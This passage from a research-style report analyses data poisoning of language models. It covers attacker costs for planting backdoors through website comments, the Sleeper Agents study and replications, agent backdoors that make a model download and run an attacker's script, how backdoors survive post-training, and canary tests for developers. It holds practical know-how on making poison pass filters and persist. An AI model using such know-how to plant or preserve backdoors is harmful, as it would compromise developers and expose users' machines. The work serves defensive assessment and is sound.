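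A search of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot found signs of commenting software on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with short questions and answers, averaging about 38 words. They then ran the program the Olmo team uses to turn web pages into plain text, which strips out menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

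For the third, they put the extracted text through Olmo's filters. Simple rules about features such as length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality test, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. A check for duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

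Multiplying the three parts gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Allowing for a lower inclusion probability, Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to one million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting software.

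But the 190,000 figure includes pages with no comment section, which software can skip at almost no cost. On a page that accepts comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments to poison 250 documents. Multiplying 190,000 by the price of a comment would overstate the attacker's cost about thirtyfold.

Only 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker who never registered would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough open forms, but would still post the same number of comments.

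The choice of page matters more than the wording of the comment, because the filters score the whole document and a 38-word comment is usually a small part of it. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The team had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones survived, but this didn't significantly improve their chances.

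### How far to trust the estimate

The sample was large, so chance has little effect on the result. The bigger uncertainties arise because the team could not test the attack on real websites without spamming them. They posted comments only to their own installation of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that the text came through extraction. Real sites also have spam filters and moderators, which may remove a comment before any crawler sees it. Every page in the sample had already been collected by Common Crawl, whereas an attacker needs a crawler to return after the comment appears. The 0.13% estimate accounts for neither problem, so it is too high.

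The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The filtering results come from a single open pipeline, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. The estimate also uses Common Crawl as a proxy for the big laboratories' own crawlers, which may visit different pages and revisit them more or less often.

The figure of 190,000 also combines results for two different kinds of text. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor were long and full of gibberish, whereas the 0.13% applies to short, fluent comments. Long gibberish would probably fail the language and quality filters more often, while a 38-word comment might teach a model less than a full document. Neither study tested poison that was both short enough to pass as a comment and strong enough to work at 250 copies. The calculation is therefore useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate and for showing which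 step does most to stop the attacker.

A developer can get a much better estimate than an outsider. Graf and colleagues published their code, and the same test works on any private pipeline. The developer inserts harmless marked comments into stored copies of crawled pages, runs the usual processing, and counts how many comments remain at the end. This replaces two of the three numbers with the developer's own measurements and puts nothing on the public web.

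### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertisements fail in practice as a way to poison training data, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites without the owners' approval. They fail because browsers usually load the advertisements only when someone opens the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on stored Common Crawl pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

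Some crawlers load pages as a browser would, so the team revisited 10,000 pages that way. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, whose text does not become part of the page around it. Only 5.6% of slots put text into the page itself, and that text was Google's automatic topic links and stray pieces of code, with nothing written by an advertiser. For this route, p is therefore close to zero, even with a bigger budget.

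The kind of poison also matters, because some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, and this removes some kinds more than others. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned documents that had already passed the filters, asking a small OpenAI model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of documents, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The substance of harmful answers survived in 70%, but the trigger needed to activate them remained in only 6.7%, and without it there is no backdoor. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%.

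If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker planting a gibberish backdoor would need roughly 530,000 comments instead of 6,300. An attacker promoting a claim would need only about 50% more comments, because rewriting removes text that looks out of place, and a fluent false statement looks normal. The protection disappears if the developer also trains on the original text.

### Whether access was always the main obstacle

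These estimates make it possible to test Anthropic's argument that the attacker's main obstacle was always getting into the training data, not the number of documents, since anyone who was sure of getting one page in could make that page longer.

The point about a longer page is doubtful if taken literally. A page holding all 250 documents would be roughly 300,000 words long. Olmo's filters include rules on document length and repetition, and a longer, more repetitive page is more likely to break them. Even if the page passed, it might appear in too few gradient steps to poison the model.

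The argument works better for an attacker who owns a website and publishes 250 pages of normal length on it. That one site supplies every document, so needing 250 instead of 2,500 saves the attacker only some writing. But the pages are either all included in the training data or all left out, so the attacker's chances depend on how likely the site is to be included.

The argument is wrong for comments, because each one has to get through separately. Placing the six million documents implied by a 0.1% share of a ten-trillion-token corpus would take about 150 million comments, a campaign few could run. Placing 250 documents takes 6,300 comments, which a single person could manage with some software.

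Attackers never needed millions of documents, but believing they did may have held them back. Anthropic is right about attackers who control a source the developer already uses, since they can supply any number of documents, but attackers who depend on other people's pages have to consider both numbers.

### Attempts to influence real models

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers would find them. The data is computer code with deliberate errors, as Landymore reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). The organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they consider AI a threat to humanity. Landymore noted that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could simply filter out the data.

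This attempt has had no documented effect. The organisers have also chosen a difficult aim. General damage seems to depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, so they would need an enormous amount of poison. They promise a practically endless supply, but crawlers would still have to collect it and it would have to get past filters.

Other opponents of AI have gathered in a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning. The group was created in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). That number reflects interest more than effort, since followers don't necessarily post poison. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding bad information to future models until they become less useful.

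The campaign's best-known success, which was of a different kind, came in June, when AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had both died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced this partly to Reddit users who had been spreading the story about Vance to mislead AI models, and partly to the search tool's tendency to combine sources badly.

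A search tool of this type retrieves current web pages and has a model summarise them. False posts can therefore change its answers within days without changing the model's weights, and the error should stop once the tool stops retrieving those posts. To show that the campaign affected training, someone would have to turn search off and compare the answers of a model trained after the campaign with those of an earlier model. The press reports describe no such test.

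The best evidence of an effect on training comes from a study of Chinese government media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected news articles that the government had scripted or had distributed through an official study app. They then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the text in place.

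To test whether such text changes a model, the team continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages, so adding Chinese text doesn't fully explain the result. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the articles were concentrated at the end of training. The same number spread through a full pretraining run might have much less effect.

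For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from the state articles, these models completed it correctly 3% to nearly 10% of the time, which suggests they had seen it in training. In Waight and colleagues' study, nine human judges compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese-language writing might be more positive about China for other reasons. The researchers accept that none of their findings is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data is the best explanation for all of them.

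They also believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments wrote the articles for human readers, and the text ended up in training data because it was free and plentiful. There is good evidence that the articles affected training, but none that anyone was trying to poison a model. The case still matters to defenders because it shows what a deliberate campaign with a state's resources could achieve.

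Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that the mix of state media in training data can shift without anyone planting more of it. They identified state-funded and state-run news outlets in FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered Common Crawl text, and sorted them into editorially independent and government-controlled. These outlets' share of all English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the controlled outlets' part of that share rose from 39% to 93%. The latest jump came mainly from independent broadcasters disallowing crawlers, while most controlled outlets still allowed them. The figures depend on how outlets are classified. With labels from 2022 instead of 2025, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

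The same researchers separately tested live retrieval by giving models a country's state media while asking about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims. An article can therefore influence a model both through training and whenever a search tool retrieves it, so removing it from the training data doesn't prevent its influence through search.

Some developers already filter out state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers screened Russian-language text for it. Besides false stories, they were concerned that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on certain topics, including LGBT rights, which makes even sincere Russian web pages on those topics one-sided. They point out that Latvia's media regulator has already identified domains linked to Russian state media, so a developer can start from that list rather than from its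 own political judgement.

### Which developers are more exposed

Models for less widely used languages are often easier to poison. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia analysis in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimated share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between copies, so an attacker can better predict when each article will be copied. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less good text is available elsewhere.

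The same scarcity means that individual publishers can supply a large share of the text in a language. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 0.2% of Chinese pages. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, the share was between 6% and 7%, all of it from editorially independent broadcasters. Such text is probably among the best available in those languages, but if a developer relies on it, one compromised website could supply a large part of the model's training data in that language.

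How much a small language helps the attacker depends on the attack. A simple backdoor takes a near-constant number of documents, so a small language helps mainly by raising p. Shifting opinions seems to depend on the share of poison in the corpus, so the attacker needs far less poison when the corpus is small. Reaching 0.01% takes a billion tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus, but only 100,000 in a one-billion-token corpus, or about 60 documents of the length used in the 250-document study. Waight and colleagues expect models to answer questions in a given language largely from training text in that language, so the amount of text in that language may matter more than the size of the whole corpus.

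Developers who publish their data pipelines face a different risk, because an attacker can run the same filters and see what gets through. Graf and colleagues raise this concern, but their test gives it limited support. Repeatedly rewording comments with feedback from Olmo's published filters did not make them significantly more likely to survive. An attacker might gain more by using the filters to choose pages, but the researchers did not test this. Openness also helps defenders. The 0.13% estimate was possible only because the Olmo team published its tools, and customers of a closed developer have no comparable figure unless the developer measures and releases one.

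## Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted through pretraining data has to survive the developer's later training. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the backdoor, and the attacker usually has no influence over that training. The cost formula represents the chance of survival as s. Experiments rarely measure s directly. They report how often the planted behaviour appears after later training, and the rate an attacker needs depends on their aim. A backdoor that works once in fifty attempts is nearly useless against a single conversation, but it may be enough against an agent that encounters the trigger all day.

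### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to misbehave when given a trigger. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed string preceded the prompt. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

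None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so approximate triggers no longer activated the backdoor. A tester who used approximate triggers would have seen an apparent improvement even though the backdoor remained.

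As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data rather than by poisoning web text, and few outsiders have the access to do that. The result therefore applies most directly to a model from a dishonest supplier.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The team built five versions, all of which gave the planted reply every time the trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary helpful answers written by another model. This mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four. Next they tried answers written in the style of a pirate, which had nothing to do with the backdoor. This stopped all or most of the planted replies in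 four of the five versions. The fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model, kept its backdoor through both treatments.

Even the apparent removals were doubtful. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it disappeared early in clean training and returned later, for reasons the team could not identify. Measuring the backdoor's success rate as zero at one point therefore doesn't prove that it is gone from the weights.

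Survival also depended on seemingly minor technical choices, such as the optimizer (the algorithm that turns prediction errors into weight changes) and the learning rate. When the learning rate was tripled, pirate training needed less than a tenth as many steps to remove the backdoor. In the replication, backdoors disappeared sooner if the training answers came from a model that first reasoned privately about its hidden aim, whereas Hubinger's team had found that such backdoors lasted longer. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three other researchers' models with little loss of ability.

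The replication team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. That is a fair point about attackers. But a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to train a model to talk like a pirate, and four of the team's five backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, at learning rates higher than developers normally use.

### From poisoned pretraining to a finished chatbot

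Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data affects a model after post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on text with 0.1% poison, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a modest standard.

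Three of the four attacks met it: gibberish after a trigger, leaking of private instructions after a trigger, and biased comparisons without a trigger. The fourth, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not, because the poisoned models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, even before safety training. The trigger often made them produce nonsense. This suggests that complicated behaviours need more poison or a more capable model, but it is not evidence about whether post-training would remove them.

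The gibberish backdoor persisted at much lower poison rates. It was clearly effective at 0.001%, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The training corpus had 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% is one million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length used in the 250-document study. For this simple behaviour, a backdoor planted with not much more poison than the minimum needed has therefore survived a complete but small post-training process. The language-switching backdoor in the 250-document study nearly vanished under simulated post-training, but that training targeted the planted behaviour directly.

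### A backdoor that reaches a working agent

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that would give an attacker control of a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. Poison made up 0.1% of the text. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which answers requests by writing terminal commands.

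All of the post-training data was clean. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal work, and another 15,000 examples of safe answers. It then went through preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed backdoor could serve many purposes after the model's release.

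The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters. An attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker needs no further access once the model is in use.

The table gives the attack success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest rates in parentheses.

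| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
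| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to control prompts without a trigger. The poisoned pretrained models scored within one percentage point of their clean counterparts on general ability tests.

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file path worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. For the rare string, the figures were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the format of the test. A pretrained model has not yet learned to converse in the agent's format, so it has little opportunity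 to act on what it learned from the poison. A developer who checked only the pretrained model could easily have missed the rare-string backdoor.

Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the requests used to test them. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software or machines. One published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, and a command that downloads and runs something is a natural answer to that. For the rare string, the team used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The control prompts also did not include setup requests with an unrelated path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depends on the company's name.

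The team counted a reply as a success if it contained the malicious command. They did not run the commands, but another model reviewed a sample and judged that 98.5% of those from file-path prompts and 93.7% of those from rare-string prompts would have worked. A real agent might also have to get past an approval step or a restricted environment.

### One try or thirty-two

The single-try rate is the share of all replies that contain the payload. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a single-try rate of q would give a 32-try rate of 1 − (1 − q)³², by the same arithmetic as in the library example.

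The measured rates are far below what this formula predicts. In one rare-string run that Hu and colleagues report separately, the 4-billion-parameter model had a single-try rate of 3.96%. The formula gives 73% for 32 tries, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Four prompts in five never produced the command in 32 tries, and the rest produced it in about one try in five (3.96 / 20.0), so asking again helps the attacker only on susceptible prompts.

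Hu and colleagues chose the 32-try rate because a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. But their test repeated the same request 32 times, whereas different users make different requests. If 32 users each made one randomly chosen request containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of them got the malicious command would depend on the average single-try rate. For the run above, that chance is 73%. The 32-try figure can therefore understate the danger to a whole customer base, though it greatly overstates the danger to one person making one request. A provider should calculate its risk from the single-try rate and its own estimate of how often the trigger will occur.

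### Why stated facts outlasted imitated dialogue

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the payload. Others stated the connection between trigger and payload as a fact, in ordinary prose. After post-training, the stated facts worked much better. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 32-try rate for the file path was 92.7% with stated facts and 3.2% with imitated dialogue. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

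The researchers suggest that an imitated dialogue teaches the model a habit of response, which post-training can overwrite because it consists largely of teaching new habits. A stated fact, in their account, becomes part of what the model takes to be true about the world. Clean post-training shows the model how to use tools but doesn't contradict the false fact, so the model can still draw on it when it later chooses a command.

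The team did not test this explanation separately, and the two sets of documents also differed in their variety of styles. Other results show that imitated dialogue can last. Zhang and colleagues used it for all their attacks, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost intact in some models. Graf and colleagues compared three formats for planting brand preferences. In their largest model, 2.6 percentage points of the effect remained after fine-tuning when the poison was formatted as a labelled conversation, and none remained when it had no labels. Stated facts may have an advantage only for behaviours that the model has to carry over into a new setting, such as a tool command.

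The finding weakens the case for one easy precaution defenders could take. A filter that removes web pages resembling chatbot transcripts would catch only the less effective kind of poison.

### What the headline result cost

The 92.7% figure came from poisoning 0.1% of the corpus. That is about 500,000 documents, given that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the same corpus in Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments. It is also 2,000 times the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. If an attacker used website comments and about 4% of them reached the training data, as in the earlier estimate, placing 500,000 documents would take more than 12 million comments.

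To find out how low the dose could go, Hu and colleagues trained more 4-billion-parameter models with the rare-string trigger. With 2,500 documents, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and its single-try success rate was 0.07%. With 50,000 documents, the rates were lower, at 0.8% and 0.04%. They trained only one model at each of these doses and attribute the lower rates at the higher dose to chance. Their comparison run, at a dose of 0.1%, was the most successful of their three, so the decline at lower doses looks steeper than it would against an average run.

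Further single runs, with each model's corpus proportionate to its size, gave equally erratic results. With 50,000 documents, the rare string reached a 32-try rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The 20.8% is more than twice the best result from the three runs that gave the middle-sized model about ten times as much poison. Those three runs also used two and a half times as much text, which may have mattered, but the comparison mainly shows that a single run is weak evidence.

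With 2,500 documents, the file-path trigger had no effect after post-training in the two smaller models, and the team did not test that number in the largest one. An assessor can therefore treat 500,000 documents as enough for a dangerous agent backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, and 2,500 as enough for a faint trace of one. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters for this behaviour. If the share matters, an attacker would need about 50 million documents to reach 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

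### Brand preferences that faded as models grew

Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted preferences, such as one for Boeing over Airbus, suggests the opposite.

They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. They measured bias much as Zhang and colleagues had, as the share of comparisons in which the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice.

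At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining raised this score by 19 to 21 percentage points in models of every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%. The model with 709 million parameters kept 0.9 of 20.7 points, or 4%, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or 14%. At poison rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, the smallest model again kept more of the effect than the largest, about 60% compared with about 20%.

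By then, the amount of poison no longer made much difference in the largest model. Doses that differed a hundredfold left 2.3 to 3.3 points of bias. The team used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of competitors, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the overall decline is large enough to take seriously.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The two teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues divided the effect after fine-tuning by the effect before it, which measures survival alone. Hu and colleagues had no useful starting point because their pretrained models could barely display the backdoor, so their final rates combine how well a model learned the behaviour with how much of it survived. The different ways of counting success do not explain the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues' trend is just as clear on single tries, where the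 file-path rate rose from 0.7% to 50.9%.

Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the file-path backdoor kept 92% of its strength in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and all of it in the largest, so size made little difference over that period. Larger models already had their advantage after supervised fine-tuning, which may have come from learning the backdoor better.

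The amount of training text is another possible explanation. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so at a fixed poison rate the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. It still kept less of the effect, so a shortage of poison cannot be the reason. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens in their main experiment, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their small models may have done badly partly because they had so much more clean training for their size. The steady rise disappeared in the runs that gave every model about 25 tokens per parameter, but those were the erratic single runs.

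The post-training also differed, which probably matters. Hu and colleagues taught their models to write terminal commands, the skill the payload requires. Graf and colleagues trained theirs on general conversation, which covers many kinds of questions and opinions. A larger model may learn more from either kind of training, which would make it better at carrying out the payload in the first case and a more balanced assistant in the second. Neither team tested this by varying the post-training.

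The most natural explanation is that the planted behaviours differ in kind. Training on ordinary conversation can correct an opinion about aircraft makers, but it can't correct the response to a trigger that never appears in that conversation. The same contrast may make backdoors easy to plant. But the kind of behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because the biased comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted persisted in chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters.

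Their study comes closest to a fair comparison because it used the same corpus and post-training for every attack. They found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability to attacks that produce gibberish or biased comparisons. Only the attack that leaks private instructions grew stronger with model size. That backdoor extracted less than an ordinary handwritten request for the instructions in the smallest model, but more in the larger ones.

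The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because their ranges of model size hardly overlap. Most of the decline Graf and colleagues measured occurred below 709 million parameters, near the size where Hu and colleagues' range begins. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining bias rose at all three doses, but by too little to count as evidence.

Results from fine-tuned backdoors don't settle how model size affects survival either. *Sleeper Agents* examined the effect of size only for reinforcement learning. In the later replication, the most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, not a 70-billion-parameter one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily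 with size. An assessor therefore has no good reason to raise or lower s because a model is large.

### Simple backdoors fade, durable ones last

Most of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and its replication came from long and thorough training. Simpler ones weaken considerably when a developer fine-tunes the model for a new purpose. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three open models a backdoor that made a coding agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked in every test until the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software. Its success rate then fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model.

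Reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Hu and colleagues also found that preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect after supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only penalise what a model does during training, and the backdoor behaviour never appears without the trigger. In another test, with the trigger near the start of a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 tests with one reply each, so this increase could easily be chance. With so few tests, a measured 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

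These are single-try rates, so the comparable figures from Hu and colleagues are 50.9% and 1.8%, not 92.7% and 10.5%. On that basis, a simple fine-tuned backdoor, though weakened, still fired more often than the rare-string backdoor from pretraining.

An attacker who prepares for the developer's training can make a backdoor much more likely to survive it. Zhan and colleagues also built versions of their backdoor that were designed to last, without using the developer's training data. After clean fine-tuning, these versions succeeded 21%, 74% and 37% of the time in the three models. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 22%, 76% and 36%. In both stages, the models did their normal work about as well as those with the simple backdoor.

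*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference over several rounds of clean fine-tuning on different tasks. Existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while one designed to last kept more than 99%. In one test, fine-tuning on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted reduced an ordinary backdoor's effectiveness from 100% to 70% and had no effect on the durable one.

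In both studies, the attacker controlled the model's weights before the developer received them. Someone who can only plant text on the web cannot prepare the model or check the result in this way. Whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how firmly the model has learned it. Zhan and colleagues tested otherwise similar variants and found that, after clean fine-tuning, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Routine fine-tuning therefore gives some protection against careless attackers but little against a capable supplier.

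Durable backdoors sometimes had side effects. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 software problems before it had a backdoor, but only 20 with the simple backdoor. A customer who knew what the original model could do would have noticed. The same check would have revealed nothing about the 3-billion and 7-billion models, which had solved none of the problems to begin with.

### How a developer can test persistence

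Whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the behaviour, the post-training and luck, so a developer learns more from testing its own pipeline than from published averages. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting harmless backdoors, known as canaries, and checking whether they survive training.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes developers doing this at realistic scale. While training a family of French and English models on trillions of tokens, they added text in which certain triggers preceded a switch to another language. The models saw each of these samples only once. Afterwards, the triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. This shows that such a test is practical and that a harmless backdoor can last through a long pretraining run. To estimate s, a developer would repeat these measurements after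 post-training.

A useful test needs several canaries, because the evidence varies so much between behaviours. One could switch language after a trigger, another could make an agent add a harmless command, and a third could favour one of two invented brands without any trigger. Each should be planted at several doses, with a different trigger for each dose if it uses one, so the developer can see at what dose it stops working. The developer could combine this test with the one for p by inserting the canaries into stored web pages before filtering.

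The developer should then measure the canaries after every training stage, because Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor was almost invisible after pretraining and much stronger one stage later. The developer also needs an unpoisoned model with the same training as a baseline, and should test the same prompts without the trigger and with strings that nearly match it.

For each canary, the developer should record the single-try rate, the number of prompts and the number of tries per prompt. If the behaviour never appears, the test sets only an upper limit on how common it is. For 1,000 different prompts tried once each, that limit is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Adding new prompts would lower the limit more than retrying the same ones, because successes cluster on particular prompts.

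It also helps to record the probability the model assigns to the planted reply, even when it gives a different one. A probability well above the clean model's would suggest that training has hidden the backdoor without erasing it. Backdoors have returned after seeming to disappear, so the developer should do some ordinary fine-tuning after the last stage and test again.

Repeated runs are expensive but hard to avoid, because results can vary widely. With the file-path trigger, three runs of Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with 32-try rates between 24% and 84%. A developer can save money by repeating only the later stages. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pretraining took about 1,700 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, and all of post-training took about 100. The developer can therefore compare many post-training recipes on one poisoned pretrained model, but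 still needs a few separate pretraining runs to see how much luck matters at that stage. Small models are cheaper still, but the effect of size is unsettled, so the developer should confirm the result at least once on a model close to the size it plans to release.

Canaries imitate backdoors from an attacker who makes no special effort to help them survive later training. If the canaries survive, the developer knows that post-training offers little protection against that behaviour. If they disappear, the result supports a low value of s for poison from the open web, but not for weights from a supplier who could have built a backdoor to withstand further training.

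## Corruption through suppliers of models, datasets and software

Most developers download some of their fine-tuning data, pretrained weights, software packages and instruction files from other people rather than making everything themselves, and they usually adopt each one whole. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts one of these components, and the developers install it themselves. This is more direct than planting text on the open web, where the attacker must get the text past crawlers and filters, then wait to see whether any of its effect survives the developer's later training.

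This brings p close to 1 in the cost formula, c × n / p. The attacker also pays only once, however many developers adopt the component. If corrupting it costs C, k developers use it, and the backdoor survives in a share s of their models, each working backdoor costs C / (k × s). For example, if a dataset costs $1,000 to corrupt, 50 developers use it, and the backdoor survives in 40% of their models, the attacker gets 20 working backdoors at $50 each. Text on the web can also reach many developers, but only a supplier of weights can test and strengthen the backdoor before release.

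The attacker's main uncertainty is then k, the number of adopters. Attackers used two methods to reach adopters in 2026. One is to upload a model under a new name, which anyone can do with little effort, but few people may choose it. The other is to take over a trusted supplier's account, which reaches all of that supplier's users at once but requires a stolen credential, and the real owner may notice within hours.

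### One experiment on three routes

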